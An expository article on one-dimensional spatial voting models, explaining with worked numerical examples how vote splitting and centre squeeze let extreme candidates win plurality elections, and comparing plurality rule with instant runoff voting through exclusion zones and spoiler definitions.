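# Why plurality voting does not favour moderate candidates: vote splitting and extreme winners in spatial models

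## The model: voters and candidates on a line

Under plurality rule, also called first-past-the-post, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, with or without a majority. It has historically been the most common way to elect one person to one office. When two candidates run, plurality rule favours the centre, as one might expect, since a candidate in the middle of the political range is never very far from any voter, while a candidate at one end is far from most. With three or more candidates, it does not reliably favour the centre. A very simple model is enough to show that the outcome then depends on where the candidates stand relative to one another, and has little to do with what voters think of moderation.

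### Positions, distances and votes

This spatial model represents politics as a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). Each voter and each candidate has a point on the line, and voters prefer nearer candidates to farther ones. "Moderate" means nearer the centre and "extreme" means farther from it. The words describe only position, not competence or honesty. When voters are symmetric about the middle of the line, the centre is 1/2.

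The electorate is large enough to treat as continuous, and votes are measured as shares of the total. In the basic case, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the length of any interval equals its share of the electorate. For example, 10% of voters are between 0.25 and 0.35. Candidates' positions are fixed. Each voter votes for the nearest candidate, so the boundary between two neighbouring candidates' voters is the midpoint between the candidates.

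Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, illustrate the set-up with four candidates, A, B, C and D, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85. The midpoints between neighbouring candidates are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.625, so with voters spread uniformly from 0 to 1, A gets 25% of the vote, B 10%, C 27.5% and D 37.5%.

| Candidate | Position | Share when all four run | Share in a contest against D alone |
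|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 25% | 52.5% |
| B | 0.3 | 10% | 57.5% |
| C | 0.4 | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| D | 0.85 | 37.5% | – |

D wins under plurality rule, even though D is the most extreme of the four candidates and would lose to any one of the others in a two-candidate race.

The line comes from economics. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, placed buyers evenly along a line, such as a town's main street or a transcontinental railway, and asked where two shops would set up along it. Distance could also represent any quality on which tastes differ, such as the sourness of cider. Hotelling also argued that the Republican and Democratic parties were moving closer together for the same reason that rival shops do. Hinich and Munger (2012), in *The spatial model of Downs and Black*, credit Duncan Black and Anthony Downs with turning this idea into a theory. Black, a Scottish economist,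 published the central theorem in 1948, and Downs published *An Economic Theory of Democracy* in 1957.

Tomlinson and colleagues point out that every result for uniform voters also holds when opinion is spread unevenly, as it is in practice, provided that voters judge a candidate's distance by how many other voters stand in between. A position can then be a percentile, so that a candidate at 0.3 has 30% of the electorate to the left. Voters are uniform over percentiles by definition, whatever the distribution of opinion.

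This depends on an assumption about how voters judge distance, which matters when the electorate is lopsided. Suppose half the voters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the other half evenly between 0.2 and 1. A candidate at 0.1 is then at the 25th percentile and a candidate at 0.6 is at the 75th. If voters judge distance by how many voters lie between them and a candidate, the two candidates tie. If they use plain distance, the boundary between the two candidates' supporters is at 0.35 and the left candidate wins with about 59% of the vote. Plain distance is the usual choice, though it is an open question which measure is closer to how people think.

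The distribution of voters matters in larger fields of candidates, although Hotelling's view that an uneven spread of buyers would make no essential difference is reasonable for two shops. When Tomlinson and colleagues test the same four candidates on an electorate concentrated around the middle, with voters judging candidates by plain distance, C wins under plurality rule instead of D. Uniform voters are therefore a good starting point, but results for them do not automatically apply to every electorate.

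### The median voter theorem

The best-known result about voters and candidates on a line favours the centre. The median voter has half the electorate on each side. If voters prefer nearer candidates, the candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate in a two-candidate contest.

In a head-to-head vote, the median voter's favourite candidate, C, beats any rival, R, whether R is to the left or the right. The midpoint between C and R separates their supporters. Because the median voter prefers C, the midpoint lies between the median voter and R. C therefore wins the median voter, everyone on the far side of the median voter from R, and anyone between the median voter and the midpoint, which adds up to more than half the votes. This argument sets aside exact ties, in which the median voter is equally far from two candidates.

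Black was writing about committees rather than elections. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the 1948 article, reports that Black was looking for the motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority, and showed that it is the median member's favourite. The proof needed only what Black called single-peaked preferences, not distances. Preferences are single-peaked if each member has a best point on the line and likes options less the farther they lie from it in either direction. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial models of political competition under plurality rule*, a survey of the field, notes that if three candidates stand on a line, no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, even when voters disagree completely about who is best.

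A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist the Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate who beats every other candidate in two-person contests. A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every other. In the field of four above, C is the Condorcet winner and D the Condorcet loser. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) extends the terms slightly, applying them to points on the line instead of candidates. With uniform voters, the point 1/2 is a Condorcet winner, since nobody standing elsewhere can beat a candidate there, and the end points 0 and 1 are Condorcet losers.

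Black went further and held that the Condorcet winner is the right person to elect. In *Examination of Some Methods of Election in Single-Member Constituencies* (Black 1987), a chapter of a book first published in 1958, he defines the best candidate for a single seat as the one, if any, who could get a majority in a direct vote against each of the others. This is a judgement about what elections are for, and one can reject it while accepting the theorem. Someone who thinks an election should reward strong first-choice support will not be troubled that plurality rule passes over the Condorcet winner.

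The theorem is about a series of two-candidate contests, so it does not predict the winner of a plurality election with three or more candidates. In the example, 62.5% of voters prefer C to D, including all of A's and B's supporters. But each voter can name only one candidate, and A's and B's supporters name A and B, so their preference for C over D is not counted. D needs only more votes than each of the other three candidates, whose highest share is 27.5%.

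With two candidates the difficulty disappears, because the election is itself the two-person contest, and the candidate nearer the median voter wins. This is also why two candidates who can choose their positions and care only about winning both end up at the median, as Osborne shows. Much of plurality rule's reputation for favouring the centre seems to rest on this two-candidate result, which is sound but doesn't extend to three candidates.

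The theorem also does not imply that plurality rule must fail to elect the Condorcet winner when there are three or more candidates. In the bunched electorate, the Condorcet winner, C, does come first. In such races, we have to work out the votes to know whether the Condorcet winner wins.

### What it would mean to favour the centre

"Favours moderates" can mean several things, and a rule may do one without the others.

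The weakest is centrist bias. A rule has centrist bias if the winner tends to be nearer the centre than a candidate picked at random from the same field. The comparison with a random pick is necessary because the winner can only be somebody who ran. If every candidate stands between 0.4 and 0.6, the winner will be a moderate even if chosen by lottery. The same comparison is needed for extreme winners. When candidates are spread uniformly over the whole line, a lottery elects somebody outside the middle two thirds one time in three, so a voting rule that does so equally often favours neither moderates nor extremists.

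The four candidates stand on average about 0.24 from the centre. D, the plurality winner, is 0.35 away, and C is 0.1 away. In this field, plurality rule therefore elects a candidate further from the centre than a random draw would on average. But centrist bias is a claim about many fields, so one example cannot settle it, and the question has no definite answer until we specify how the candidates' positions are determined.

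A moderating effect is a stronger property, and Tomlinson and colleagues distinguish two versions of it in their 2023 paper. Both refer to some central interval that excludes both ends of the line.

The combinatorial guarantee is that the winner always comes from the interval if at least one candidate stands in it, no matter how many others run or where they stand. Such an interval is called an exclusion zone. The probabilistic tendency is that when candidates take random positions, the chance of a winner outside the interval goes to zero as the number of candidates grows.

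The guarantee implies the tendency, provided that random candidates have some chance of landing in the interval, because the guarantee applies whenever at least one candidate lands there. If each does so with probability 2/3, five candidates all miss the interval in about one election in 243, and ten almost never do. The converse does not hold, since some rare arrangement of candidates might still let an extreme one win. Neither version settles what to expect with three or four candidates, because the tendency concerns ever larger fields and the guarantee does not determine who wins within the interval.

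So a rule can have centrist bias when there are few candidates and still have no moderating effect in either sense. Plurality rule with uniform voters and randomly placed candidates is an example. With three candidates, the winner tends to be more central than a candidate chosen at random. This tendency weakens as the number of candidates grows, and in the limit the winner's position has the same distribution as that of a randomly chosen candidate.

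Instant runoff voting (IRV) is the alternative to plurality that reformers most often propose. Australia and Ireland have used it since the early twentieth century, and Maine and Alaska have adopted it more recently. Voters rank the candidates, and the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated. Each ballot that ranked that candidate first passes to the next name on it, and the process repeats until one candidate remains. In the field of four, B is eliminated first with 10%, and those votes divide equally between A and C. A now has 30%, C 32.5% and D 37.5%. A is eliminated next, all of A's voters move to C, and C wins with 62.5%. IRV does not always elect the Condorcet winner, because it counts only first places at each stage, as plurality does, and so can eliminate a candidate whom most voters would accept.

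### What the model takes for granted

Four assumptions do most of the work.

Tomlinson and colleagues defend the assumption of a single dimension with evidence from the United States, where a person's view on taxes is a very good guide to their views on immigration, guns or abortion. This evidence covers only one country, and it shows that the line summarises voters' views there fairly well, not that nothing else affects their votes. The median voter theorem depends heavily on the assumption. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion fails once candidates differ in more than one dimension. On a plane, the equivalent of the median would be a point with half the voters on each side of every straight line through it, and Osborne observes that such a point exists only in exceptional cases. Without one, there may be no Condorcet winner.

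Under *sincere voting*, everyone votes for the nearest candidate, even one with no chance of winning. In the example, B's 10% stay with B while D wins. Real voters might see that B can't win and vote for someone else.

The model assumes *full turnout*, so even voters far from every candidate vote. In reality, someone at 0.6, who is 0.2 from C and 0.25 from D, might reasonably abstain. If such voters did, candidates with a wide gap between them and a neighbouring candidate would lose votes, and D's lead depends on such a gap.

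Candidates in the model have fixed positions and do not decide whether to run. Hotelling's shops did move, and most of the work Osborne surveys is about candidates who change position. Tomlinson and colleagues fix positions partly because they doubt that real politicians can work out their best position, and partly to isolate the effect of the voting rule. If an extreme candidate wins in this model, the rule and the field of candidates are enough to explain the result, without primaries, donors or angry voters.

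Some smaller assumptions are that voters know where the candidates stand, care only about position, and dislike a candidate to their left as much as one equally far to their right. The last assumption excludes a voter just left of centre who prefers any candidate on the left, however far out, to any on the right. Osborne regards this symmetry as a convenience in the two-candidate theory, where the main result holds without it as long as voters' preferences are not too lopsided. It matters more with several candidates, because it puts the boundaries between their supporters at the midpoints between neighbouring candidates, and those boundaries decide who wins.

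## How vote splitting works: a candidate's share depends on the nearest rivals

The midpoints between neighbouring candidates decide how the votes fall, so with uniform voters a candidate's share takes one line of algebra. Suppose a candidate stands at *x*, with the nearest rival on the left at *l* and the nearest on the right at *r*. This is a flanked candidate, one with rivals on both sides. The candidate's voters run from the midpoint (*l* + *x*)/2 to the midpoint (*x* + *r*)/2, and the length of that stretch is

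(*x* + *r*)/2 − (*l* + *x*)/2 = (*r* − *l*)/2,

or half the distance between the two neighbours.

An outermost candidate has a rival on only one side. The leftmost candidate, at *x* with a neighbour at *r*, wins every voter to their left and those in the nearer half of the gap to that neighbour, for a share of *x* + (*r* − *x*)/2 = (*x* + *r*)/2. The rightmost candidate, at *x* with a neighbour at *l*, wins a share of 1 − (*l* + *x*)/2.

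None of these expressions includes the position of the centre. The factors of one half appear only because neighbouring candidates split the gap between them equally.

The share of a candidate with rivals on both sides also doesn't depend on where the candidate stands between them. In the field of four, with A at 0.2, B at 0.3, C at 0.4 and D at 0.85, C gets half the distance from B to D, which is 27.5%. If C moved to the exact centre of the line, C's share would stay the same, B would gain five points and D would lose five, but D would still win with 32.5%. To win, C has to move past 0.6. At 0.7, twice as far from the centre as C's original position, C wins with 27.5% because D falls to 22.5% and A and B get 25% each.

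An outermost candidate gains half a point of the vote for each point they move towards their neighbour, but this only sometimes brings them closer to the centre. If all the candidates stand right of centre, the leftmost gains votes by moving right, away from the centre.

When voters are not spread evenly, a candidate's share is the proportion of voters between two midpoints, one with the nearest rival on each side. The interval between these midpoints has the same width wherever the candidate stands between those rivals, but moving shifts it over denser or thinner parts of the electorate, so the candidate's own position also affects the share. If voters judge distance by percentile, the share again depends only on the positions of the two rivals.

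### One withdrawal is not enough

C and D split the 45-point gap between them, so each gets 22.5 points from it. D also gets all 15 points between 0.85 and the edge, while C gets only five more points, half of the ten-point gap between C and B. D therefore leads C by 37.5% to 27.5%.

D is nevertheless the Condorcet loser, which *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) describes as a standard definition of a weakest candidate. Plurality rule elects D because A, B and C split 62.5% of the vote.

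D can still win if one of the three withdraws.

| Who withdraws | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 10% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| A | – | 35% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | – | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| C | 25% | 32.5% | – | 42.5% |

D still wins if any one of A, B or C withdraws. A withdrawing candidate's votes go only to the immediate neighbours, so D's share changes only if C leaves, and then it rises. B's withdrawal brings C closest to winning, but half of B's votes go to A, and C is still five points short. D loses only if two of the three withdraw, and then whichever one remains wins.

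### Flanked candidates in a narrow field

When three candidates stand at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, all moderate positions, the one at the centre comes last. The centre candidate gets half of the 1/3 gap between the two rivals, which is 1/6 of the vote, and the rivals tie at 5/12 each. In a two-person contest, the centre candidate would beat either rival by 7/12 to 5/12.

This follows from a general result proved in *Replicating Electoral Success* (Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues, 2024), a study of candidates who copy earlier winners. If voters are uniformly distributed and every candidate stands strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, only the leftmost or rightmost candidate can win.

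The proof uses only the share formula. Any two candidates in that range are less than 1/2 apart. A candidate with rivals on both sides gets half the distance between the nearest two, which is less than 1/4 of the vote. The leftmost candidate gets all the voters from 0 to 1/4 and some beyond, so more than 1/4 of the vote, and the rightmost likewise gets more than 1/4. Both outermost candidates therefore finish ahead of everyone between them.

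The range can't be any wider. If five candidates stand at 0.23, 0.24, 0.5, 0.76 and 0.77, the outer four are just outside the limits. The centre candidate gets 26% of the vote, the two outermost get 23.5% each and the other two get 13.5% each, so a candidate with rivals on both sides wins.

The outermost candidate who wins need not be extreme. Every candidate in such a field is within 1/4 of the centre, and when all the candidates are on one side of it, an outermost candidate may be the most moderate. With candidates at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the one at 0.5 wins with 55%. Moderation also helps in the contest between the two ends. The leftmost candidate's share is the average position of the two leftmost candidates, and the rightmost candidate's share is the average distance of the two rightmost candidates from the right-hand edge. The winner is therefore at the end where the two outermost candidates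 are, on average, farther from their own edge. Among candidates at 0.3, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the one at 0.6 wins with 42.5%, while the one at 0.3 gets 37.5% and the one at 0.5 gets 5%.

The formula penalises a candidate for having close rivals on both sides, not for standing at the centre. If the rivals of a candidate at 1/2 stand at 0.1 and 0.9, the centre candidate wins with 40% to their 30% each. Rivals can crowd a candidate on both sides almost anywhere on the line, so nearly any position can win or lose, depending on where the rivals stand.

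Samuel Merrill found the same pattern in simulations in the 1980s. His 1985 article, as quoted in Electowiki's *Center squeeze*, describes a "squeeze effect" that lowers Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The effect appears when candidates are less spread out than voters, and it is particularly strong under plurality rule, runoffs and IRV. It occurs, for example, when all the candidates are in the middle half of a uniform electorate.

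### Spoilers and centre squeeze

Vote splitting happens when similar candidates divide the votes that any one of them would have received alone, which helps a dissimilar rival. Vote splitting and the "spoiler effect" can each occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) uses the usual definition of a spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. The field of four has no spoiler by this definition, since D still wins if any one rival withdraws, but it is a very clear case of vote splitting.

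The definition fails here because too many candidates are splitting the vote. Suppose only B, C and D run. D wins with 37.5%, against 35% for B and 27.5% for C, but if either B or C withdrew, the other would beat D. B and C therefore spoil the election for each other, a possibility Delemazure (2026) also notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones*. If A also runs, D still wins and the opposition is more divided, but B and C no longer count as spoilers because A would still divide the vote if one of them withdrew.

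A wider definition, used in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), solves this problem. It counts a spoiler effect whenever removing some *set* of losing candidates changes the winner, so the field of four qualifies. But so does every election whose winner would lose a two-person contest to at least one other candidate, since removing everyone else would make that candidate win. Under this definition, a spoiler effect means roughly that the rule has missed the Condorcet winner, and the definition does little to explain why.

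*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) argues that a voting rule should prevent a candidate *b* from spoiling the election for a candidate *a*. This happens when *a* would win without *b*, more voters prefer *a* to *b* than the reverse, and neither wins when both run. In the race between B, C and D, 65% of voters prefer C to B, so B spoils the election for C, but C does not spoil it for B.

They include the condition because majorities can run in a circle, with *a* beating *c*, *c* beating *b* and *b* beating *a*. In that case, the arrival of *b* may be a fair reason to elect *c* instead of *a*. With uniform voters on a line, the candidate nearer the centre wins every two-person contest, so no such circle can occur, and the condition only identifies whose victory the newcomer spoiled.

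A spoiler effect can occur without vote splitting in a race with only three candidates. If they stand at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75, their shares are 30%, 32.5% and 37.5%, so the candidate at 0.75 wins. If the candidate at 0.1 withdrew, the one at 0.5 would win with 62.5%, so the candidate at 0.1 is a spoiler under all three definitions. But the candidates at 0.1 and 0.5 are hardly similar. The one at 0.5 is closer to the winner than to the spoiler, and the one at 0.1 would lose to the winner even if the candidate at 0.5 withdrew.

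This is better called centre squeeze, in which a central candidate who would beat each rival in a two-way race loses because rivals on both sides take the first-choice votes. Vote splitting is the broader process of similar candidates taking votes from one another. Both occur in the field of four, where C is squeezed in large part because B is close.

Under plurality rule, a single spoiler always takes votes from the candidate it causes to lose, though the two need not be similar. A withdrawal can only add votes to the candidates who remain, so if S withdraws and A overtakes the previous winner, R, more of S's voters must have moved to A than to R. On a line, A must also be S's immediate neighbour, because only S's neighbours gain votes.

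Some other voting rules lack this link. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) recounted the ballots of 999 Scottish council elections under a range of rules to look for spoilers. For each spoiler, they checked whether the spoiler's first-choice voters preferred the candidate who lost a seat because of the spoiler or the one who gained it. Under the rule closest to plurality, where each voter names one candidate and the several with the most votes win seats, these voters preferred the candidate who lost the seat in 97% of 159 cases. Under one version of the Borda count, which awards points according to the candidates' places on each ballot, they did so in only 6% of 224 cases, so the spoiler had usually helped the candidate they preferred. Voters cast these ballots under a proportional system and might have ranked candidates differently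 under another rule.

### Clones and strategic nomination

The formal study of similar candidates goes back to *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman 1987). Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other candidate wins if none of them does. Independence of clones is a property of a voting rule, whereas vote splitting happens in a particular election.

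Plurality rule fails the test, as Tideman shows with an example from his own childhood. At 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's all ranked Michelle second, the two were clones, and Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

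Some voting rules instead reward similar candidates for running together. Under the Borda count, a candidate's score improves relative to the others' if the ballot includes a near-copy whom every voter ranks just below that candidate. Failure of independence of clones therefore covers more than vote splitting.

In another respect it is much narrower, because exact clones are rare. On a line with uniform voters, two candidates at different points are never clones if anybody else is running. If two neighbouring candidates are a distance *d* apart and a third stands outside them, the third candidate's boundaries with the pair are *d*/2 apart, and the voters between those boundaries rank the third candidate between the pair. B and C are 0.1 apart, so 5% of voters rank A between them and another 5% rank D between them.

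Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who would have to leave for the pair to become exact clones. This share is 0.1 for B and C, compared with an average of 0.5 over all pairs in any field of four. B and C are therefore close, and their combined 37.5% equals D's share. But Tideman's condition does not apply to them because they are not exact clones. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a few voters rank two similar candidates apart, so the clone condition guarantees nothing about vote splitting.

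A voting rule that is independent of clones can still be affected by other spoilers. In Holliday and Pacuit's simplified version of a real mayoral race, 37 voters rank the Republican first and the Democrat second, 29 rank the Democrat first and the Progressive second, and 34 rank the Progressive first and the Democrat second. Plurality rule elects the Republican. IRV, which is independent of clones, eliminates the Democrat and elects the Progressive. Yet 66 of the 100 voters prefer the Democrat to the Progressive, and 63 prefer the Democrat to the Republican. The Republican is a spoiler under IRV, though not a clone of either rival, because the Democrat would have won if the Republican had not run.

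The young Tideman used *strategic nomination*, entering a candidate to change who wins. It is a deliberate act that can exploit vote splitting or other effects. In a two-way race, C would beat D with 62.5% of the vote. D's supporters could try to change that by entering a decoy who takes votes from C without winning too many. A decoy anywhere between 0.1 and 0.35 would work, such as B at 0.3.

A closer copy of C does not work. A decoy at 0.39 is the leftmost candidate, takes every voter from the left edge to 0.395, and wins with 39.5%. A decoy at 0.41 leaves C as the leftmost candidate, and C wins with 40.5%. Two candidates this close together divide their votes very unevenly, because the outer one gets the voters on the outer side. If the decoy stood at exactly 0.4 and split the votes equally with C, each would have 31.25% and D would win. Real voters would probably not notice a difference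 of 0.01, so an equal split is more realistic for candidates that close together.

A candidate can also do the opposite and withdraw to help a similar candidate. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic voting and nomination*, compares several rules and finds plurality the most vulnerable to strategic exit and the Borda count the most vulnerable to strategic entry. In the field of four, no candidate can stop D by withdrawing alone, so exit takes cooperation. Parties help to arrange this, as Tideman observes, but they also keep the whole electorate from choosing among similar candidates.

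### When extremists split the vote

Vote splitting can also happen between extreme candidates. If a fifth candidate, E, joins the field of four at 0.9, A, B and C keep their 25%, 10% and 27.5%. D now has a rival on each side and falls from 37.5% to 25%, while E takes the other 12.5%. C, the Condorcet winner, now wins the election because two similar extremists have divided the votes that D alone would have received.

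The winner also depends on how close E is to D. C wins if E is anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95, but if E is at 0.97, D wins with 28.5% because E is too far out to take enough of D's voters.

E is a spoiler under all three definitions. D would have won without E, and 87.5% of voters prefer D to E, so by Holliday and Pacuit's criterion this is a spoiler effect that a voting rule should prevent. Yet E's entry elects the candidate whom majorities prefer to each of the others. The criterion compares D's result with and without E, but does not take into account whether D should have won without E. One can accept it as a requirement for voting rules and still welcome the result of this election.

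Moderates are more likely than extremists, though, to have rivals on both sides. A candidate at 1/2 has half the line on each side where rivals may stand. A candidate at 0.95 has only a twentieth of the line on the outer side, and so is likely to be the outermost candidate unless the field is large. The outermost candidate loses votes only to the neighbour on the inner side and keeps every voter out to the edge. But the stretch out to the edge is short for a candidate at 0.95, who therefore needs a wide gap on the inner side to win. A rightmost candidate at 0.95 gets 10% of the vote if the nearest rival is at 0.85, and 35% if the nearest rival is at 0.35.

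## Which positions can win if rivals may stand anywhere

Under plurality rule, a candidate can win from any position on the line except the two end points, given enough rivals in the right places. An extreme candidate needs a wide gap on the inner side to win, but a moderate rival standing in that gap is not always enough to prevent the win, because other candidates can take votes from the moderate. Under some other voting rules, one moderate in the right place is always enough.

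### Exclusion zones

An exclusion zone is a set of positions that always contains the winner if any candidate stands in it. In their 2025 paper, Tomlinson and colleagues allow any such set, not only intervals, and require the guarantee to hold however ties are broken. The whole line is always an exclusion zone, since every candidate stands on it, so only smaller zones can protect moderates.

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner protects moderate candidates as much as possible. If voters are distributed symmetrically about 1/2, it always elects the candidate nearest 1/2, so every interval centred on 1/2 is an exclusion zone, as is the point 1/2 itself. Under IRV with uniformly distributed voters, the smallest exclusion zone runs from 1/6 to 5/6.

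The zones of a voting rule are nested, meaning that of any two, one lies inside the other. Suppose instead that zone S contains a position *s* outside zone T, and T contains a position *t* outside S. Suppose also that only two candidates run, one at *s* and one at *t*. The winner must come from S, so the candidate at *s* wins. But the winner must also come from T, so the candidate at *t* wins, which is a contradiction.

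There is therefore a smallest zone, made up of the positions that all zones share. This set is a zone because if a candidate stood in it and someone outside it won, the winner would be outside at least one zone that contained a candidate, which contradicts the definition of a zone. With symmetric voters, the smallest zone always includes 1/2, because a candidate there wins any two-candidate race.

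A rule guarantees more to moderates when this zone is smaller. If a zone contains *x*, and some field with a candidate at *x* elects somebody at *y*, the zone must also contain *y*. Finding fields with extreme winners is therefore enough to show that a rule guarantees little.

### Adding candidates until a chosen one wins

In their 2023 paper, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when voters are spread uniformly along the line from 0 to 1 and the candidates all stand at different positions, any candidate not at 0 or 1 can be made the plurality winner by adding more candidates. Nobody already in the field has to move or drop out.

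The proof uses only the share formula. Add a candidate at 0 and another at 1, unless somebody is already there, so that X has rivals on both sides. Let L and R be the nearest rivals to the left and right of X. Let *a* be half the distance from L to X, and *b* half the distance from X to R. X's share is *a* + *b*, and candidates who join beyond L or R don't change it.

We can add new candidates from 0 to L and from R to 1, close enough together that no gap there is wider than *s*, half the smaller of *a* and *b*. Each candidate strictly inside these intervals gets half the distance between its two neighbours, which is at most *s*, and a candidate at either end of the line gets at most *s*/2, so all of them are far behind X.

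That leaves L and R. L gets *a* from the gap next to X and at most *s*/2 from the outer side. Since *s*/2 is at most a quarter of *b*, L's total is less than *a* + *b*. R's total is smaller than X's for the same reason, so X wins.

For example, suppose the only candidates are at 0.05 and 0.5. The candidate at 0.5 wins with 72.5% of the vote. The proof makes the candidate at 0.05 win by adding one candidate at 0 and 40 more at intervals of 0.0125 from 0.5125 to 1, for a total of 43. The candidate at 0.05 then gets 25%, the one at 0.5 gets about 23.1%, the one at 0 gets 2.5%, and nobody else gets more than 1.25%.

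This method uses more rivals than are needed to elect the candidate at 0.05, but the theorem also covers candidates who start with rivals right beside them. The winner's share must be larger than the average, so a candidate can win with share *v* only if more than 1/*v* candidates run. If X stands at 0.5 and rivals are already at 0.49 and 0.51, X can never get more than 1% of the vote, and can win only if more than 100 candidates run.

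The end points are an exception. A candidate at 0 and the nearest rival split the voters between them equally. If that rival stands short of 1, the rival also wins some voters on the other side, and so finishes ahead. A candidate at 0 or 1 therefore cannot win if anybody stands between 0 and 1.

Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) conclude that the smallest exclusion zone of plurality rule with uniform voters is the open interval from 0 to 1, which contains every position except the two end points. Any zone must contain 1/2, and by the theorem it must then contain every other position between the end points. The only larger zone is the full line. Adding just one end point does not produce a zone, because candidates at 0 and 1 would tie.

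Even a candidate at an end point can win if several rivals may occupy the same position. Suppose one candidate stands at 0 and four stand at 1/2. The four divide 75% of the vote and get 18.75% each, so the candidate at 0 wins with 25%.

### Electorates that are not uniform

If voters judge distance by percentile, the theorem already covers every electorate. For voters who judge by plain distance, Tomlinson and colleagues prove a second version in the 2023 paper. It requires the density of voters (how thickly they are spread at each point) to be continuous and above zero everywhere between 0 and 1. Any candidate not at an end point can then win if the right rivals enter.

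A continuous density is nearly flat over a short enough stretch. If *f* is the density at X's position, then for some distance *δ* the density stays within 25% of *f* on the stretch from *δ* left of X to *δ* right of X. We can choose *δ* small enough that no other candidate is in this stretch, and then add a candidate at each end of it.

X wins the middle half of the stretch, which has width *δ*, so it gets more than 3/4 of *δf*. Each of the two new rivals wins a width of *δ*/2 on the side facing X, where the density is below 5/4 of *f*, so it gets less than 5/8 of *δf* there. Placing enough candidates close together along the rest of the line then leaves every other candidate with fewer votes than X, and the two new rivals with too few votes on their outer sides to catch up with X.

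This works only if the density of voters is positive. Suppose no voters are between 0.4 and 0.6, and candidates run at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The candidate at 0.5 gets no votes, and adding more candidates does not help.

Whether a candidate at an end point can win depends on how voters are distributed. If voters become steadily more numerous from left to right, a candidate at 0 always loses to the nearest rival, who wins the denser half of the gap between them. If they become steadily less numerous, the candidate at 0 wins the denser half, and can win the election if other candidates stand just to the right of the nearest rival.

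### How few candidates it takes

The 43-candidate field above is unlike almost any real ballot, but three candidates are enough to cause the failure. An anonymous reviewer gave Tomlinson and colleagues a three-candidate construction that produces the same failure for any interval centred on 1/2. For the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, candidates could stand at 0.08, 0.88 and 0.92. They get 48%, 42% and 10% of the vote, so the candidate at 0.08 wins from outside the interval, although the candidate at 0.88 stands inside it.

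The winner in this example is hardly more extreme than the runner-up, so it is a weak case against plurality rule. A stronger example has candidates at 0.08, 0.6 and 0.74, who receive 34%, 33% and 33% of the vote. The candidate at 0.08 wins, even though the one at 0.6 is only a tenth of the line from the centre.

A candidate at exactly 1/2 gives more protection. With three candidates, the winner must have at least a third of the vote. If the other two are on the same side of the centre, the candidate at 1/2 gets more than half and wins. If they are on opposite sides, each is an outermost candidate whose neighbour stands at 1/2. The left one, at *l*, gets

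(*l* + 1/2)/2,

which is at least 1/3 only if *l* is at least 1/6. By symmetry, the right one can win only from 5/6 or below. If they stand at exactly 1/6 and 5/6, all three candidates tie. Apart from that tie, the winner is always strictly between 1/6 and 5/6.

These limits are exact. With candidates at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.835, the one at 0.17 wins with 33.5% of the vote, while the other two get 33.25% each.

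The protection weakens quickly when the moderate is slightly off centre. By the same calculation, if the moderate stands at a point *m* between 1/2 and 2/3, a candidate to the left can win only from 2/3 − *m* or above. This limit is about 0.067 for *m* = 0.6 and disappears at *m* = 2/3.

With four candidates, even a moderate at 1/2 can lose. An extreme candidate near 0 whose nearest rival is at 1/2 gets slightly over a quarter of the vote. That share is too small to win a three-way race, but it can win a four-way race if the other three candidates split the rest almost equally. For example, the candidate at *x* wins if the four stand at *x*, 1/2, 1/2 + *x* and 1 − *x*, for any *x* between 0 and 1/4.

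| Position | Share | Share when *x* = 0.05 | Share against the candidate at 0.05 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1/4 + *x*/2 | 27.5% | – |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% | 72.5% |
| 1/2 + *x* | 1/4 − *x*/2 | 22.5% | 70% |
| 1 − *x* | 1/4 | 25% | 50% |

The shares follow from the formulas for outermost and flanked candidates. The candidate at *x* gets (*x* + 1/2)/2. The one at 1/2 gets half the distance between *x* and 1/2 + *x*, which is 1/4 for any *x*. The one at 1/2 + *x* gets half the distance between 1/2 and 1 − *x*, and the one at 1 − *x* gets the remaining 1/4.

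The candidate at *x* therefore wins, however small *x* is. When *x* = 0.05, this candidate would lose a two-way race heavily to either central candidate and tie with the one at 0.95. If the candidate at 0.95 moved to 0.94, the one at 0.05 would be the Condorcet loser, beaten by every rival in a two-way race, but would still win the plurality vote with 27.5% against 25.5% for the runner-up.

Adding more candidates does not restore the guarantee. Those who join between 0.55 and 0.95 take votes only from each other and from the candidates at those two positions, and each gets at most 20%. So the candidate at 0.05 can win a race of any size from four candidates up, even when a rival stands at the exact centre.

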